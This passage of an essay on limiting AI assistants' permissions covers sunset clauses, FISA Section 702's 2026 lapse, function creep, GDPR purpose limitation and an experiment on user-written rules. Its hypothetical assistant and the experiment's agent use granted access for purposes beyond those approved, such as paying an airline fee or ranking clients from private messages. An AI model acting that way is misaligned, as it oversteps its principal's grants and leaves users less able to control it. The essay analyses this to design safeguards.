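According to the Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws*, the early reviews probably cleared a backlog of weak agencies, after which the remaining agencies learned how to survive and the process became routine. The same could happen with Dana's grants. Her first round of renewals might remove several she had forgotten, and later rounds hardly any. (The institute also associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That is hard to believe of a review procedure, and the estimate shrank when the researchers left out poorly matched states.)

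Few members of the public took part in the reviews. Public hearings typically drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials Stephens surveyed heard only from the licensed professions under review. When legislators rejected the reviewers' advice, it was mainly because of pressure from professional associations. Renewing an AI's permissions could be just as one-sided, because the company that wants Dana to renew them would normally also design the renewal screen.

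### Renewing surveillance powers

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed soon after the September 2001 attacks, gave the government new surveillance powers, some of them temporary. When the temporary powers were about to expire in late 2005, Congress extended them for three months and then, in March 2006, renewed most of them. It extended the few that remained temporary several more times before they lapsed in March 2020.

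Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and then search them for information about Americans. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that members of both parties have pressed for reforms each time the law has come up for renewal. The end date has therefore done part of what Hamilton hoped by bringing the argument back before Congress, although until 2026 Congress always renewed the law.

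Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026. After several short extensions, the House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill. Democrats had refused to support a renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence.

Collection continued after the authority lapsed. A court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law allows collection to go on until that approval expires. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of communications collected. This is the exception for work in progress at its widest, since agencies may still be using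 the authority nine months after it lapsed. Some people would call that a sensible safeguard, but it also means that letting a power expire doesn't immediately end its use.

By early December 2026 Congress still hadn't renewed FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, lawmakers hadn't settled whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill. More than two dozen groups had asked them not to, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. If the renewal is part of the defence bill, a member who wants to require warrants for searches about Americans may have to vote against the whole bill to object. Democrats take control of Congress in January and would probably add stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*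 (2026). So whoever chooses the date of a renewal can influence its terms.

End dates may also make people more willing to accept a power. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, had 1,639 American adults read proposed laws, some with sunset clauses and some without. The clauses didn't raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, with no matching effect on conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives may not carry over to AI, but the general risk does. Dana might agree to a permission she dislikes because it is "only for three months", and then renew it without much thought.

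### Designing the renewal

Terms can vary with the stakes. Dana might let the assistant renew library loans for a year, pay bills for three months and book travel for one trip at a time. Long terms for harmless grants raise the number in force but leave her more attention for the others. If she makes two grants each month, one for a year and one for three months, and renews none of them, she ends up with 15 in force, only three of them the riskier kind.

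The renewal screen should prompt Dana for a new reason. She allowed bill payments because she had run up two late fees, but if her electricity company now collects its money automatically, that reason may no longer apply. The screen could show her what the assistant paid, what went wrong and what it may still do, and then leave the reason blank for her to fill in. If the assistant fills it in, she is only clicking "yes" again. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information, contrary to what their supporters claim. An expiry date alone won't give Dana better information either, so the renewal screen has to provide it.

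It is less obvious whether grants should come up for review together or separately. Common Cause wanted states to review agencies in the same field at the same time, and the same approach makes sense for grants that interact, such as email sorting and bill payments. But the defence bill shows the danger of a single vote on everything. The software could show related grants together, let her decide on each one separately, and spread the groups over the year.

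A limit on consecutive renewals caps the number of grants in force. If Dana could renew each three-month grant at most three times, none would last more than a year, and she would never have more than 24 in force, even if she renewed everything. But she could get around the limit by making the same grant again the next day. The limit is useful only if reaching it leads to something different, such as a question about the whole arrangement or a period without the assistant.

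### Bad moments and tired users

Any fixed date can fall at a bad time. Dana's bill permission might end while she is in hospital. When Section 702 was about to lapse, people close to the intelligence agencies worried about a gap in collection just before the World Cup. McDaniel quotes a former National Security Agency lawyer who didn't consider the lapse a "horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

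Early warnings help, and so does letting Dana move the date forward. A grace period also helps, but it effectively lengthens the term. If every three-month grant ran for an extra month, the number of grants in force would level off at 8 instead of 6. For bills, the assistant could instead keep paying only its usual payees until Dana answers.

Renewal requests also take up attention. With 24 grants on three-month terms, Dana would face 96 decisions a year, and people who face many similar prompts tend to stop reading them. Yearly terms would cut that to 24 but would leave unwanted grants in force longer. No term length avoids both problems, which is another reason to reserve short terms for the few grants that matter most.

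### When refusing is no longer realistic

By the time a grant comes up for renewal, the principal may be unable to manage without it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes how this happens in companies. A team gives an agent access for a trial, the trial turns into everyday use, and the original access stays in place. When an auditor asks about it, the business may already depend on the agent. The writer works for a company that sells access-management software, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the sequence is plausible.

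Underhill and Ayres note that people who come to rely on a temporary law are likely to join the campaign to renew it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. If Dana doesn't renew, she has to go back to paying her own bills. If she renews a poor assistant just to avoid that, her renewal is weak evidence that she approves of the assistant.

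Expiry doesn't necessarily reverse what happened in the meantime, either. *After the sunset*, a study of temporary laws, argues that they can keep affecting people's behaviour after they expire. Dana may likewise keep ignoring her bills after the assistant loses permission to pay them.

A trial period in which the principal decides unaided is one way to make refusal realistic. In the two weeks before the renewal date, Dana could pay her bills herself, using a list from the assistant of what is due. At six bills a month, she would have about three to pay. She would find out how much trouble the assistant saves her and whether she can still do the job, and she might spot a payment it should never have made.

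No direct evidence yet shows that such trials would change what people renew. They could backfire, because two tedious weeks might make Dana so glad to have the assistant back that she accepts broader terms. A short first term may work better, since she would decide before losing the habit of doing the work herself. Companies have another reason to hold the first trial early, because it requires staff who still know how to do the work.

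## Function creep and limits of purpose

An expiry date limits how long a grant lasts, but not what the assistant does with it in the meantime. An AI's authority can grow when the principal makes more grants or when the AI puts an existing grant to more uses. Dana let her assistant pay bills under $50 because she had run up two late fees. In December it used the same permission to pay an airline's $45 change fee, which had nothing to do with late bills. She had made no new grant, so a ledger of her grants would still have listed 24.

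This second kind of growth is called *function creep*, the gradual extension of a system beyond the function for which people accepted it.

### Koops on function creep

Writers on surveillance and technology used the term "function creep" for years without defining it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

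"Transformative" means that the system now does something different in kind. If Dana's assistant sorts 900 emails a month instead of 600, it does more of the same job. If it starts deciding which of her clients must wait for an answer, its job has changed, even though it still only moves messages between folders. The change is "imperceptible" because it looks like more of the same, and "contestable" because nobody has had a chance to argue about it. Koops points out that people who call something function creep expose the change in kind and call for the debate that was missed. The new use may still turn out to be good.

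He relates function creep to several other ideas, including *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. Dana might not have wanted to rank her clients until she had software that could do it.

The U.S. Social Security number is a well-known case, and most of the change took about forty years:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1936 | The government starts issuing numbers to record workers' earnings for their pensions |
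| 1943 | President Roosevelt orders federal agencies to use the number when they set up new systems of account numbers for people |
| 1962 | The tax authority starts using it to identify taxpayers |
| 1970 | A new banking law leads banks to collect their customers' numbers |
| 1976 | Congress lets states use it for taxes, welfare, driver's licences and vehicle registration |

Each step was public and had a sensible reason, since using a number that most people already have is cheaper than inventing another. Each step also made the next one easier. By the end, a pension account number had become close to a national identity number, although nobody had decided in any one of those years to create one. From 1946 to 1972, new cards carried the words "not for identification".

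In 1974, Congress tried to limit the use of Social Security numbers by generally barring government agencies from denying people benefits for refusing to disclose theirs. But it exempted many existing uses, and two years later it added exceptions for states. By the time people objected, too many offices depended on the numbers for them to give them up.

### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a rule against this kind of change, called *purpose limitation*. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. When they rely on consent, it must be freely given, informed, unambiguous and specific, so someone who agrees to one use of their data hasn't agreed to another.

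A new use of personal data isn't automatically forbidden. If an organisation has neither fresh consent nor a suitable law to rely on, it must consider the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

Suppose the GDPR covers Dana's firm, and her AI assistant reads her calendar and messages to arrange client meetings. After a few months, it starts using the same information to judge which clients deserve her time. It offers some of them early appointments and lets the others wait.

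| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak. Both concern Dana's time, but finding a client a slot is different from deciding whether they deserve one |
| Context of collection | Clients shared their availability to arrange a meeting and wouldn't expect software to mark them down for it |
| Nature of the data | Mostly ordinary, but a client may mention an illness when postponing, and health data has extra protection |
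| Possible consequences | Some clients get worse service and don't know why |
| Safeguards | None yet. The firm could exclude the text of messages, or leave the ranking to Dana |

The ranking looks incompatible, because four of the factors count against it and the firm has done nothing about the fifth. Lawyers could disagree, since the law doesn't assign weights to the factors, and the firm might argue that clients know busy people set priorities.

 

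A milder version would probably pass. If the assistant only added up the hours Dana spent with each client and showed her the totals, the link to scheduling would be closer and the clients would lose little. Both versions need the same permission to read her calendar, so a list of permissions wouldn't show the difference.

Purpose limitation governs personal data and doesn't cover authority as such. When the assistant pays the change fee from Dana's own account, she objects that it used a power she had granted for a different purpose, which the rule wasn't written to address. The GDPR also exempts people's purely personal or household activities.

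British company law has a closer counterpart. Directors may use their powers only for the purposes for which the company gave them, so a board that can issue shares to raise money may not issue them mainly to outvote a shareholder who opposes it.

A similar rule for AI agents would have to require a stated purpose for each grant. It would also need a compatibility test, since few people want an assistant that stops whenever something unforeseen happens. The GDPR's factors adapt fairly well if we replace the nature of the data with the nature of the power, and add whether the principal can undo the result. Someone other than the agent should decide doubtful cases. The rule would also have to settle who pays when an agent goes beyond the purpose. If the user always pays, as under Meta's terms for Muse, the company has little reason to care what a permission was for.

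### What regulators have said about AI agents

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. The report sets out early thinking, not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The ICO lists several new risks, including organisations setting purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks.

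In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report, the ICO tells organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing and not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The ICO also expects that more capable agents may find new uses for personal data by themselves, and it holds the organisation responsible when they do.

Some of the people the ICO consulted suggested that users could gradually give a system access to more information as they see that it works. That is a reasonable way to build trust, but it is also how Dana ended up making 24 grants. The ICO left "collective disempowerment" outside the scope of its report.

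Spain's data protection authority followed with guidance in early 2026. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the authority warns that adding an agent to an existing service usually changes how that service processes data, so the organisation must review whether it still complies with the law. A firm that replaces a simple calendar tool with an agent therefore shouldn't assume its old assessment still holds.

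The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) confirm that purpose limitation applies when companies collect personal data from the web to train AI models. The guidelines don't deal with agents that act for a user.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has reported the most concrete result. Its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several companies had committed to drop plans to train their AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from users' private messages. Someone who connects an agent to their email wants help with email, so training on the messages would have been a clear change of purpose. It would also have affected everyone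 who wrote to them, most of whom wouldn't know that an agent was reading their messages.

### Enforcing a purpose in software

Software can check the amount of a payment much more easily than its purpose. Dana's ledger lists "Avoid late fees" as the purpose of her bill-paying permission, but her bank can see only a payment of $45. Designers therefore have to enforce a limit that software can check and that roughly matches the purpose.

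One option is to limit the assistant's actions and resources, such as which companies it may pay. Ordinary software can enforce such limits reliably. But they can't stop the assistant from ranking clients, because ranking uses the same calendar as scheduling. They could only restrict what the assistant does next, for example by letting it propose meeting times but not delay replies.

Another option is to check each action against what the user asked for. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, five use context, such as the user's request, to predict what an agent should be allowed to do. If Dana asks for a meeting on Tuesday, the software can infer that the agent needs her calendar but not her bank account. This approach comes closest to enforcing a purpose, but the AI doing the checking can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to trick it. It also works less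 well for standing grants, because the request may be months old and only a few words long.

When an action fails the check, the software can stop and wait for a person. According to Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Fantin and Vogiatzoglou proposed this for predictive policing systems. Kornweitz objects that stopping can also do harm, for instance to someone who needs the system to issue their documents.

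Users could also set rules by consequence, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. Dana could then set one rule for spending instead of learning what dozens of tools do. The software has to know which tools have which consequences, and Yan tested whether an AI model could work this out from the tools' descriptions. When a rule banned a type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this to 11%, but the share of harmless tools that the model held up rose from 4% to 7%.

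Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little of the user, state their rules formally and enforce them without relying on an AI's judgement. None of the 21 systems they examined fully met all three criteria.

### Testing rules framed by consequence

Yan's August 2026 experiment tested how well such rules work when people write them. In its simulated day, 11 of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks. This *overreach* is, in effect, function creep within a single day.

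One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model compared each action with the assigned task, allowed some and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
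| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach. They reduced the number of prompts, but after counting the time spent writing them, they saved 13 seconds over case-by-case approval, a difference well within the margin of error. The agent completed 94.1% of the necessary actions in the first group and 96.9% in the second, and Yan reports that completion was also high in the third. The additional overreach under the rules therefore didn't come with much more completed work.

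The AI reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. It had detected every change of purpose, but users still approved 46% of the overreach. These results come from only one scripted day, so other reviewers may miss more, but they suggest that detecting creep is of limited use if a tired or obliging user approves it.

In the third group, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", which postpones the decision, and 17 of them later let the agent read private messages. Only 10 chose "never". Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without hindering the tasks.

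Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. The agent asked 31 people in the third group whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes. Many of us would find that helpful. But even excluding that call, the group approved 61% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 32% in the group that decided every time. People also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said beforehand the agent should never take.

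Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. But among the people recruited before that, the gap between the rules and case-by-case approval was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points instead of 20.

The four categories were also broad. A person who wants the agent to book a taxi but not a lounge pass can't express that by choosing "allow" or "never" for all spending. Yan suggests narrower rules based on recipient, amount or purpose, and a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. Yan would also let software turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule if the user confirms it. Because approvals often reflect fatigue, the software should ask for that confirmation at a quiet moment, not in the middle of a task.

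### Two permitted uses that make a third

Even narrow purposes can combine into something that nobody approved, much as harmless facts do in Solove's account of privacy. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that a company has authorised to read its customer records and to write to its marketing platform. When the agent copies customers' details from the records to the platform, it uses their data for advertising, which the customers never agreed to.

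Dana's assistant could do something similar. It reads her calendar to schedule meetings, and it sorts her email. If a client postpones three meetings and mentions a hospital in one message, the assistant could infer that the client is ill and start offering their slots to others. It would then be using its scheduling permission to act on information it read while sorting email. A check of each action separately would find nothing wrong.

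To catch this, software has to track where information came from as well as what the agent does with it. It can label each message, for example "email, for sorting only", and prevent the message from influencing a booking. Several of the systems Michael and Roesner reviewed use such labels, though mostly to separate private information from public.

With 24 grants, there are 24 × 23 = 552 possible flows of information from one grant to another. Dana couldn't review them all, but the software could block every flow by default and ask her to approve the few she needs. But an AI model mixes everything it reads. If it reads a private message and a newsletter together, cautious software has to label whatever it writes next as private. Labels strict enough to be safe may then stop the assistant from doing ordinary work.

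### When the purpose is "help with my work"

People rarely adopt a general assistant for a single job. If Dana accepted hers to "help with my work", ranking her clients arguably fits that purpose, and so does almost anything else it might do. An assistant that never had a definite function can't creep beyond it. Kornweitz makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that algorithmic systems are built for repurposing and that function creep is how they operate. He argues that treating it as an exception hides the question of who gets to define the proper purpose.

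Even a purpose this broad excludes training the maker's models on Dana's messages or choosing a hotel because it pays the maker a commission, since neither helps with her work.

Dana's reason for adopting the assistant also differs from her reason for making each grant. Someone who hires a cleaner to "help around the house" and hands over a key so the cleaner can get in to clean hasn't agreed to let the cleaner hold a party there. Similarly, Dana allowed bill payments to avoid late fees, and that purpose remains narrow however broad her plans for the assistant were. This reply works only if someone recorded the narrower purpose or it is obvious from the circumstances.

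Forbidding every new use would be a mistake, because some are valuable. Kornweitz mentions researchers who inferred patients' race to examine an algorithm that scored health risks without using race as an input. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Dana might also be glad of some uses she hadn't thought of.

A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to ask her the first time it wants to use a grant for a new kind of task. It would have asked in December before paying the change fee, and she could have agreed to that payment without agreeing to all similar ones. This would give her the debate that Koops considers missing, and it should produce far fewer prompts than asking about every action. Deciding what counts as a new kind of task is difficult, though, because an assistant that classed every task as "admin" would never have to ask.

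Some people want an assistant to help with anything, and they can validly agree to that. A rule about purpose gives them little protection, because almost every use fits the purpose. A monthly spending limit and a list of people the assistant may never write to would protect them better, since both apply to every task.
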